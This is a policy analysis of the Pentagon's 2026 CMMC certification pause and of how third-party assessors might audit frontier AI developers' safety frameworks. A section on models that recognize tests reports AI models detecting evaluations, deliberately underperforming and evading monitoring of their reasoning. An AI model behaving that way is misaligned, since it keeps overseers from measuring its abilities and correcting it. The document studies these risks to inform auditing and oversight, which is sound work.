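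Random assignment and pooled fees rank equal second. They have the same experimental support as re-inspection, but the researchers tested all the parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The parts probably depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the client still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency can still win business. If the program assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor still has a reason to skip work. Assignment seems the more important of the two because it stops clients from rewarding leniency with repeat business, but it is also harder to arrange when assessors specialize.

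The program could fund a pool by charging the companies it assesses, so taxpayers would not have to pay for it. Sparing taxpayers that expense is one of FedRAMP's main reasons for having clients pay. In its letter to the department, the Cyber AB lists self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification as the only options. It overlooks a pool of this kind, in which private firms do the assessments but clients don't choose them.

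Fourth, assessors could report directly to the government. Gujarat's auditors already did this, and many of their reports were false. In the GCC High case, direct contact apparently did bring out the assessors' doubts, but only in private, and FedRAMP eventually approved the product. The General Services Administration says assessors should instead record such problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. Formal findings would also be better for the agencies that rely on the report. A program could require the assessor to list everything it could not verify and send the list to the government and the client at the same time. No one seems to have tested whether assessors would fill in the list honestly while the client still chose them.

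Liability is the remedy with the weakest evidence. The settlements and the Hillmer indictment show that the government can punish deception, but not that the threat of punishment makes assessments more accurate. In Gujarat, the threat of decertification did not prevent widespread false reporting when auditors had little chance of being caught. Programs still need liability, because the other remedies mostly act on the assessor, and a client willing to stage a demonstration for one assessor can stage it again for the next. The threat of prison gives that client a stronger reason not to try than a change in who pays the assessor.

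## Why did the Pentagon suspend mandatory third-party certification in 2026?

The Defense Department suspended mandatory third-party certification on July 13, 2026, mainly arguing that it cost small companies too much and that there were too few assessors to certify everyone in time. The shortage was real, although officials exaggerated it, and GAO had warned four months earlier that the department had no plan for one. The cost argument is weaker, because most of the cost comes from meeting the security requirements, which the suspension left in place.

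### The rollout and GAO's warning

The department planned to phase in CMMC over three years. Phase 1, mainly self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. In Phase 2, from November 10, 2026, companies bidding for many contracts that involve CUI would have needed a certificate from a C3PAO. Phase 3 would have added the government's own Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and the rollout was due to finish a year later.

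In March 2026, GAO reported that the department's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy, such as goals, costs and responsibilities, but were weak on the seventh, outside factors that could disrupt the program. Private firms might not train enough assessors, and small companies might give up defense work rather than pay for certification. NIST had also replaced the version of SP 800-171 that CMMC uses. Officials told GAO they hadn't analyzed these factors because the department didn't control them, and they hadn't known they were supposed to. If problems arose, they expected to waive the requirement.

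GAO pointed out that waivers would not fix the underlying problems and that frequent waivers would undermine the program. The department's policy also advised against waivers for contracts open only to companies with security clearances. Subcontractors on those contracts would still have needed certificates, however long they had to wait for an assessor. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

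### The announcement

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its under secretary for acquisition, announced the suspension together. Davies relied heavily on data from the Small Business Administration (SBA). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, she said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. Davies also told reporters that the numbers didn't work, because more than 100,000 companies needed third-party assessments and only about 100 assessors could provide them.

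Duffey said the pause would keep companies in the defense industry that would otherwise have to leave. Stone (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, that industry executives had been giving the same warning. In a news release the same day, SBA (2026) said that many firms had left defense work or were considering leaving, but did not say how many. The claim is plausible, but it rests mostly on what companies told officials, and companies that want a costly rule dropped have a reason to say they might leave.

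### What stayed in force

Contractors that hold CUI must still meet the 110 requirements and assess their own compliance. A separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, still requires them to protect CUI and report certain cyber incidents. Davies said a few days later that the department can also send in its own assessors at any time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*.

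Law firms disagreed about whether a new contract could still require a C3PAO certificate. On July 16, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told contractors to expect the Department of War to remove this requirement from current contracts and solicitations. Two weeks later, Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that the department could still require a C3PAO assessment at its discretion under Phase 1. The department's CMMC page fits Troutman's reading better, since it limits the program to self-assessments during the pause.

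Some subcontractors may still need a certificate that the government no longer requires, because large contractors can set their own conditions for suppliers. Elbit America, for example, told its suppliers to check with their Elbit buyer before scheduling or canceling a C3PAO assessment, according to Secureframe, a compliance software company.

### Could the assessors have coped?

Davies's comparison is misleading because the 100 "assessors" are firms, not people. In its August letter to the department, the Cyber AB (2026) counted more than 110 C3PAOs and more than 1,100 certified assessors. The figure of 100,000 companies also looks high. The SBA's figure of more than 120,000 small businesses seems to include companies that could have assessed themselves. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to small contractors, bases its assessment cost estimate on about 80,000 companies.

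Even with these more favorable numbers, the assessors could not have kept up. A certificate lasts three years, so 80,000 companies would need about 26,700 assessments a year. Each assessment takes at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 367 teams. Each team would have to do 73 assessments a year, or one every three and a half working days, including preparation and the report. A team might manage that at a small, well-organized company, but probably not at most others, because each assessment covers 320 objectives.

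This estimate assumes that all 80,000 companies need a C3PAO, that their assessments are spread evenly over three years, and that every certified assessor does this work full time, though some presumably have other jobs. It also assumes that each assessor works on one assessment at a time, which overstates the load somewhat because the third assessor only checks quality and could serve several teams. But it leaves out follow-up visits to companies with conditional certificates and repeat assessments after major network changes.

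The table shows how the load changes under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Assessments needed per year | Teams | Assessments per team per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors available in August 2026, teams of three | 26,700 | 367 | 73 |
| The same assessors in teams of two | 26,700 | 550 | 48 |
| Number of assessors keeps growing until the end of 2028, teams of three | 26,700 | 920 | 29 |
| Only medium and large companies need a C3PAO, teams of three | 2,800 | 367 | 8 |

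The third row extends recent growth in a straight line. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, so the workforce grew by nearly 60 a month in the eight months to August. At that rate, it would reach about 2,750 by the end of 2028. The Cyber AB says the program was on course to have enough assessors by then. That is believable if a team can do more than two assessments a month, but growth at this rate would have left a serious shortage in 2027. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said in May that the program needed thousands of assessors. If each team did two assessments a month, the program would need about 3,300.

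The last row uses the department's earlier estimate that 8,350 medium and large organizations would need a C3PAO. The existing workforce could probably have assessed that many. The department could therefore have kept the November date for larger companies and given more time to small ones, which it was most worried about.

The number of certificates issued is weak evidence of C3PAOs' capacity, because most contracts did not yet require one and many companies therefore had no reason to hurry. C3PAOs certified about 2,000 companies between early 2025 and mid-August 2026, or roughly 1,300 a year, about a twentieth of the rate the full program would need. Three months before Phase 2, only about one in 40 of the 80,000 companies had been certified. A rush was likely, even though companies would have needed certificates only when they bid for new contracts.

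### Paying for security and paying for proof

The SBA estimates that a small company's total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. The difference is $205,200, so a company could still face about two-thirds of the cost without an outside assessor.

Other estimates cover narrower costs:

| Estimate | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment | What it covers |
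|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | $388,600 | $593,800 | Total compliance costs for a small company, at the high end |
| Defense Department | $34,277 | $101,752 | Assessment of a small company, without fixing gaps or upgrading technology |
| PreVeil | No figure | $30,000 to $50,000 | Assessment, with documentation counted separately |

The department's figures come from its analysis of the rule, as reported by SSE, an IT company. PreVeil says consultants charge another $40,000 to $70,000 for documentation, and that its own software can replace them for $3,500 a year. The SBA's release does not break down its totals, so it is unclear why the gap it reports between the two kinds of assessment is about three times the department's.

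The same distinction matters for Davies's figure of $7 billion a year. If 80,000 companies each paid for an assessment every three years, they would spend about $2.7 billion a year at the department's price, or between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion at PreVeil's. Assessments would therefore account for less than half of the $7 billion. The rest is presumably the cost of security work, much of which the companies were already required to do under rules dating from 2016.

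Small companies still had some grounds for complaint. A company that had never fully met the requirements, or had to prove that it did, would first face their full cost when an assessor was due to arrive. Callye Keen, who runs a small defense manufacturer in Virginia, described having to choose each year between buying a robot, hiring an engineer and meeting CMMC. But the suspension helps a company that falls short of the requirements only if it continues to do so, even though it has already promised to meet them.

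Documentation falls partly under both kinds of cost. A security plan helps a company run its network, but companies write some of it only to satisfy assessors. The Cyber AB complained that when it was assessed itself, advisers strongly recommended particular wording and formats, and that the effort was out of proportion to the gain in security. Cutting the paperwork written only for assessors would save money without weakening any safeguard, whether or not an outside firm does the assessment.

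### The case against audits

Davies also argued that the audits were the wrong kind of check, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A CMMC assessment shows a company's security at one moment, while attackers and networks change all the time. Davies added that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's production line running during an attack.

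Both criticisms are fair, but the remaining self-assessments also show a company at only one point every three years, and the people who do them have more reason than outside assessors to rate the company favorably. The timing problem is a reason for continuous monitoring, which could be combined with outside assessment, as FedRAMP does. Covering production lines would mean new requirements, which would be hard to reconcile with the aim of cutting costs.

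By mid-August, the department had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for information about reforming CMMC, some from groups that answered jointly. The responses ran to over 10,000 pages, and Davies said that people, not AI, were reading them. More than half of the respondents supported the pause, a modest majority given that the companies subject to the requirement had the most reason to reply. The request focused on burdens. Its seven questions, as listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, covered costs, which controls were useful or wasteful, commercial tools, self-assessment and resilience, but none covered how to get more assessors.

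One common complaint was that the department marks CUI inconsistently. A company that can't tell which documents count as CUI may protect, and pay to assess, far more of its network than it needs to. Respondents asked for disciplined marking and clear guidance on common types of data. Fixing this would lower the cost of both security and assessment, regardless of who does the assessing.

EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, also asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

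### The Cyber AB's answer

The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed when the department tried it, and that the department can't build an inspection team large enough to replace private assessors. The 2019 audit and the contractors' own doubts about their scores partly support the first point. The second seems right if DIBCAC would have to do about 26,700 assessments a year. But neither point shows that every small supplier needs a C3PAO. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also argued against loosening the standard.

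The Cyber AB argues that small companies can cope, pointing out that about 80% of C3PAOs are small businesses that had to meet the same 110 requirements. But C3PAOs are a poor sample of small defense suppliers, because most are security businesses and they needed to pass in order to sell assessments. A machine shop has less security expertise and gains less from passing.

The letter's proposals would keep outside assessment but make it cheaper. The Cyber AB wants smaller teams, quicker background checks, partial reassessments after network changes, and lighter assessments or less reporting for companies that monitor their security continuously. It also wants CMMC to recognize other certificates. If an accredited assessor had already certified a company under another security standard, the C3PAO would check only the CMMC requirements that standard doesn't cover.

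Smaller teams would help with capacity but would not solve the problem alone, as the table above shows. Partial reassessments seem the best of these ideas, because the current rule penalizes companies for improving their networks. Recognizing other certificates could save the most time, but it would make CMMC depend on assessors the department does not supervise and whose clients usually pay them.

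The Cyber AB concedes that changes to assessment would not "drastically reduce costs", because the 110 requirements are the main expense. To reduce that expense, it suggests tax credits or grants, or letting small companies work with CUI inside a secure system run by the government or a larger contractor. The department was already testing a shared system like this, Valion Cloud, which had 75 participants in July 2025, according to GAO. A shared system deserves more attention than the size of assessment teams because it would reduce the number of networks that need protecting, and therefore the number of assessments.

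PreVeil proposed a compromise in which small and medium-sized companies would assess themselves but keep evidence that the government could audit, and would face real penalties for false claims. Larger companies would still need a C3PAO. PreVeil would probably gain from this, since it sells the documentation software such companies would use. But the proposal fits the number of assessors available. Its success would depend on how often the government audited the evidence.

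### The firms that had become assessors

The suspension hit C3PAOs hardest. They had paid fees to the Cyber AB, secured their own networks to the standard that DIBCAC checks, and trained staff for a market that the department had promised would open in November. According to the Cyber AB, they can't recover any of these costs from the government as contractors can, because they hold no defense contracts. They also can't use their own DIBCAC assessments to qualify for such contracts. In December 2025, another 28 organizations were waiting to become C3PAOs, and half of them had already passed DIBCAC's assessment.

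Davies announced the suspension to reporters before the department had told the Cyber AB. Davies assured companies that money spent on security had not been wasted. That is true for a contractor whose network is now safer, but it doesn't help an assessment firm that has lost most of its expected clients. The roughly 2,000 contractors that had already paid for certification also lost an advantage, because competitors that had waited could now bid without a certificate.

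The Cyber AB asked the department to preserve the value of existing certificates and let assessments continue while it rewrites the rules. It warned that the firms and individuals it oversees had already been through a delay of about three years and would probably not survive another long one. The Cyber AB has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. If assessors leave for other work, the shortage that the department gave as a reason for the suspension will be worse when it tries to restart certification. Firms asked to train reviewers for AI safety frameworks would know this history, and some might want a guarantee of several years' work before they invest.

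### The task force and what followed

The reform task force first met on July 16. It included officials from the department's technology, acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, and from the SBA and the White House. Davies gave it 60 days for the review and about 15 more to write its recommendations, and promised to make the report public. The possible outcomes ranged from tweaks to an overhaul, and Davies and Duffey did not rule out canceling CMMC.

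On that schedule, the report would have been ready in late September. In late August, Davies would not give a new date but said the review would not turn into a six-to-twelve-month study, according to Secureframe. By October 27, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems, Federal News Network reported. The department does not appear to have decided by early December whether to restart, replace or cancel mandatory third-party certification.

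Changing the program permanently could take much longer than the review. The department can pause a phase by memorandum, but federal regulations set the size of assessment teams and the rules on reassessment. The department proposed the current CMMC rule in December 2023, and it took effect a year later. The companion rule that put CMMC into contracts took just over a year from proposal to publication, according to the Federal Register (2025). If a replacement moved at the same pace, contractors would be assessing themselves until at least late 2027.

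## What would an assessor of an AI safety framework have to judge?

The Defense Department and the Cyber AB disagree about who should check contractors' security, but both know what to check because NIST lists 110 requirements. A firm reviewing an AI safety framework would have no such list, only a document the developer wrote for itself. It would have to judge both adherence (whether the developer keeps its promises) and adequacy (whether those promises are enough). Accredited firms could probably check much of adherence now, but to judge adequacy they would need an agreed standard and better tests than anyone has today.

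### The parts of a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published frameworks. Three of the largest issued new documents in 2026: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, and the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on July 8. OpenAI wrote its document to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so an assessor would have to read both.

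Each framework starts with its capability thresholds. Anthropic has four, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the automation of research. Google also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to find out whether a model is close to a threshold, and sets alert levels meant to trigger before the model reaches it.

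Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and bounties for outsiders who find ways around them. The frameworks cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) separately, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by several people.

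The frameworks differ more in how they cover internal governance and incidents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Google describes its governance structure in one paragraph that names no office or person. OpenAI has a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. Google "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

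| Part | Adherence | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Did the developer compare its new model with every threshold? | Are the thresholds low enough, and do they cover the right dangers? |
| Tests | Did it run the tests it described, on the model it released? | Would the tests reveal the capability if the model had it? |
| Safeguards | Are the promised safeguards switched on? | Could a determined user get around them? |
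| Security of model weights | Do the promised controls work? | Would they stop the attackers who want the weights? |
| Internal governance | Did the right people review the decision? | Would they block a profitable release? |
| Incident reporting | Did it report what its policy covers? | Does the policy cover the incidents that matter? |

### Checking adherence

Many of the promises in AI safety frameworks leave records. Anthropic, for example, has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy. An assessor could check these promises much as a CMMC assessor would, by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the reporting channel. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review of this kind about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance,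 not substantive outcomes".

Other promises are almost impossible to break. Google recommends a level of security for the weights of each kind of dangerous model, but it can also go ahead if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". An assessor could confirm that Google had made that assessment, but could hardly find Google in breach. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports or to track and report any changes. It should also try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it would mostly keep its promise even if it weakened a safeguard, as long as it reported the change.

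The breaches that are easiest to find may matter least. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Any auditor would catch the delay, but only someone who knows how to run such tests would notice that they were too weak. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That change may have been sensible, but a defense contractor can't change a CMMC deadline after missing it.

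Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in one of them. An annual reviewer would have to work out which promises applied on which day.

Some changes to a framework weaken its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, it separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic makes a serious argument that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. But a review that checked only whether Anthropic followed its framework could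 have found it compliant both before and after the change.

### Why cybersecurity assessors rarely judge adequacy

NIST and the Defense Department have decided, rightly or wrongly, that 110 requirements are enough to keep, for example, submarine drawings from a foreign intelligence service. A CMMC assessor checks a contractor's network against those requirements and never has to judge whether they are sufficient. Assessors in both FedRAMP and CMMC test whether safeguards produce the intended results, but they don't decide what those results should be.

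CMMC lets contractors make some choices, such as how long an account can be inactive before they must disable it. In an AI safety framework, the developer makes almost all of the choices, including the thresholds, the tests, the safeguards and how much risk to accept.

Google will release a model that has reached a critical level once it judges that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. It may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but when this plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each can point to the others, and the total risk can keep rising while all of them follow their frameworks.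 Governments should decide whether that is acceptable, because a private assessor whose client is a developer has no authority to decide and little incentive to do so.

Anthropic seems to agree, at least partly. It says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, it is experimenting with outside reviewers, who would receive nearly complete risk reports and publish their views on the evidence and reasoning. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

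This would be a real review of adequacy, but the policy rarely requires it. Anthropic must arrange one if the Trust asks, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can criticize a decision but can't block it.

### A login and a weapons claim

The valve maker's assessor in the CMMC example has a well-defined question to settle. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) divides the multifactor authentication requirement into four objectives. The company must identify its privileged accounts, such as those of administrators who can change the system. It must also require multifactor authentication when privileged users log in at the machine itself, when they log in over a network, and when ordinary users log in over a network.

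The assessor can examine the list of accounts, the system settings and the final version of the company's policy, interview an administrator, and watch people log in. If the file server lets an administrator in with only a password, the company fails the requirement. The assessor still has to judge some things, such as how many accounts to sample, and the requirement can count as met despite a temporary gap that the company is properly fixing. But two competent assessors who saw the same logins would nearly always agree.

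Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, uses a nearly identical claim as an example in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

The assessor first has to establish who the model might help and what baseline to compare that help with. OpenAI asks whether a model meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google considers people with low to medium resources and compares the model with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline year for known weapons, but for novel weapons it gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. None of the three companies puts a number on how much help is too much, so the same model could cross the threshold at one company but not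 at another.

The assessor would next have to judge the developer's tests. A developer can put written questions to the model, or run trials in which people attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without its help. The assessor should ask for results from a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the information, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Specialists then have to judge whether the tests cover the steps that are hard enough to stop people from making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general microbiology.

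Even reassuring results leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 30 untrained people try the stand-in task with the model's help and all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate 30 people would all fail one time in 20. With 300 people, the equivalent limit would be about 1%. Both limits could be too low if the stand-in task is harder than the real one. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

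| | Multifactor authentication | No serious help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | NIST | The developer |
| Main evidence | Account lists, settings, observed logins | Written questions, trials with stand-in tasks, expert opinion |
| What would disprove it | One administrator who gets in with only a password | A real attempt, which nobody can ethically run |
| Would two assessors agree? | Nearly always | Not reliably |
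| When the finding expires | When the company changes its system | When someone finds a better way to use the model |
| Possible conclusion | Met or not met | No evidence of serious help under the conditions tested |

Developers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7, 2026 that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. "Critical" is the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and applies to models that could open up entirely new ways of causing severe harm.

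An assessor could check a rule like this more easily than the claim behind it. The assessor would only need to decide whether the developer had good grounds for ruling out the danger and, if not, whether the developer added the safeguards the threshold requires.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a login system, might behave differently because an assessor is watching. All three 2026 frameworks account for this. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to show its models won't commit sabotage, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control includes models that can recognize a test when prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to. Its second tier is for models that can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of their written reasoning.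 Google has a separate threshold for models with enough "stealth" and "situational awareness" that it can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

These warnings don't show how often models mislead testers. The evidence from 2026 that tests are becoming harder to interpret is stronger. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. Models have improved considerably since then, so the problem has probably worsened.

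In the Hillmer case, colleagues allegedly knew about the platform's flaws and could have told an assessor. A model could underperform during a test without anyone at the company knowing. Interviews with staff would not reveal this, and the assessor might have to study the model's internal workings, which takes much deeper access than asking it questions.

Many testing problems are more ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors in how the developer ran them, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. Cybersecurity exercises may measure skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack real systems. A good assessor could catch such mistakes, but only with the exact questions, settings and scoring rules the developer used.

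### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how private firms could do this work. Several of its authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organizations would gain from more auditing. But Brundage and colleagues are frank about what auditors can't yet do.

Under one proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. An audit could therefore assess both whether the developer follows its policies and whether its practices are adequate. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

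Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance. They warn that an accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer's public chatbot might be well protected while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. The company might also change a filter after the audit, or secure its public service but leave its model weights exposed.

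FedRAMP and CMMC assessors work within a boundary around the systems that handle government data. That boundary suits a buyer protecting its own information but is too narrow for AI, because a stolen or badly controlled internal model could harm people who never bought anything from the developer. But a contract requirement that covered models the government isn't buying would be unusual, and developers would probably object.

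The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit can support. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can't detect | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with the option of turning off some safeguards; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
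| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; safety arguments, decision records, incident histories and staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
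| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present, and their estimates of when each could be achieved depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control, where inspectors must assume that the other side may cheat.

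They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these figures as very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit would cost roughly three to six times the Defense Department's estimate for a small contractor's CMMC assessment, but the leading AI developers could easily afford it.

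AAL-2's limits are more worrying than its price, because auditors at that level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They reproduce some of the developer's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This is more than most AI reviews involve, but a manager who hid problems as Hillmer allegedly did might well get past them.

The proposal also delays the main reform of auditors' pay until AAL-3, when the money must come from someone other than the audited company. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would rely on disclosure, cooling-off periods and auditors having a range of clients, though they want others to urgently explore alternative ways of paying auditors. There is no technical reason to wait, because a fee pool like the one in Gujarat doesn't depend on better ways of looking inside a model.

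### What the developers' association proposed

The Frontier Model Forum published its report in August 2025, five months before the auditing proposal. Its report mainly describes its members' practices, and it excludes broader auditing and compliance with regulations. It gives third-party assessors three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work, by repeating tests, reviewing the methods, or following the argument from the evidence to the conclusion.
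- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses, including attempts to break through the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test in a specialized field.

Confirmation and robustness testing would be useful in a government program. A reviewer who checks whether a biology test measures the right thing is judging the test's adequacy, even if the developer still decides how much risk to accept. Supplementation is closer to consulting. If an AI program barred assessors from reviewing recent consulting clients, as FedRAMP and CMMC do, the firms that build a developer's tests couldn't certify the results. That could be difficult, since the Frontier Model Forum says few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

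The larger difference between the two reports is who controls the review. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the review should go, based on what they think will produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something troubling. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason. A rule like this might have helped FedRAMP get the missing diagrams for GCC High.

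### Which standards are specific enough?

Ordinary information security has the most usable standards. OpenAI already has ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, both established outside reviews of how a company protects information. NIST's catalogue of security controls could also apply to the systems that store model weights. FedRAMP and CMMC assessors could do much of this work with little retraining.

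Assessors would have more trouble deciding how much security model weights need. Google uses a scale from the research organization RAND that links security levels to the kinds of attackers they should withstand. It recommends a level slightly above 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate Google's AI research. But Google adopts only the scale's goals and principles, and quotes a warning from RAND that RAND's detailed benchmarks are not a complete standard. An assessor would need a fixed list of controls for each level, which someone could probably develop from RAND's work.

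ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, is specific enough for certification. But it covers management processes, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks, so a company could be certified even if it set a dangerous threshold. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance without pass marks. OpenAI says both inform its approach, but that claim is too vague for an assessor to check. In January 2025, NIST released a second draft of its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, but it too describes good practices without setting an acceptable level of risk.

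CAISI has more experience with the models. According to Brundage and colleagues, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. That makes CAISI a plausible author of a testing standard, but private assessors can't apply its experience until it publishes usable tests and pass marks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a public standard for AI safety frameworks. METR (2025) published a template for companies that follow the code, with headings for external assessors, model reports, responsibility for risk, serious incidents and record keeping. An assessor could inspect most of these. To comply with the code, OpenAI has promised to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow its framework.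 Both promises leave records, but OpenAI wrote its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The biggest gap is in the tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results hard to compare, and the 2026 frameworks still rely on each developer's own thresholds and judgment. A standard could start with what experts can agree on, such as which version of a model to test, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and what to record so that others can repeat the test. Agreeing on how much help with a weapon is too much would take longer. Until a public body sets that limit, a certificate of adequacy would rest mainly on the opinion of the firm that signed it.

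## Which laws and proposals already apply this model to AI?

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, as an extension of programs such as CMMC. These requirements cover the security of AI systems, not their developers' safety frameworks. The closest thing to a CMMC for safety frameworks is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would license private firms to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate.

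### The Pentagon's security framework for AI

Congress enacted section 1513 on December 18, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the framework to cover risks including insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. The framework must also address staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

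Section 1513 applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. It covers the AI system the department acquires and everything used to build or run it, such as source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods used. Much of this probably sits on the developer's own research network. A CMMC assessment can leave out a network that holds no CUI, so section 1513 covers more of an AI company than CMMC does. But it does not cover a model the department never acquires, even if the same company built it.

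The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which foreign hackers are most likely to want. Contractors would have to go well beyond CMMC Level 2 and protect these systems about as well as the government protects its national security systems, such as those it uses for intelligence and military command.

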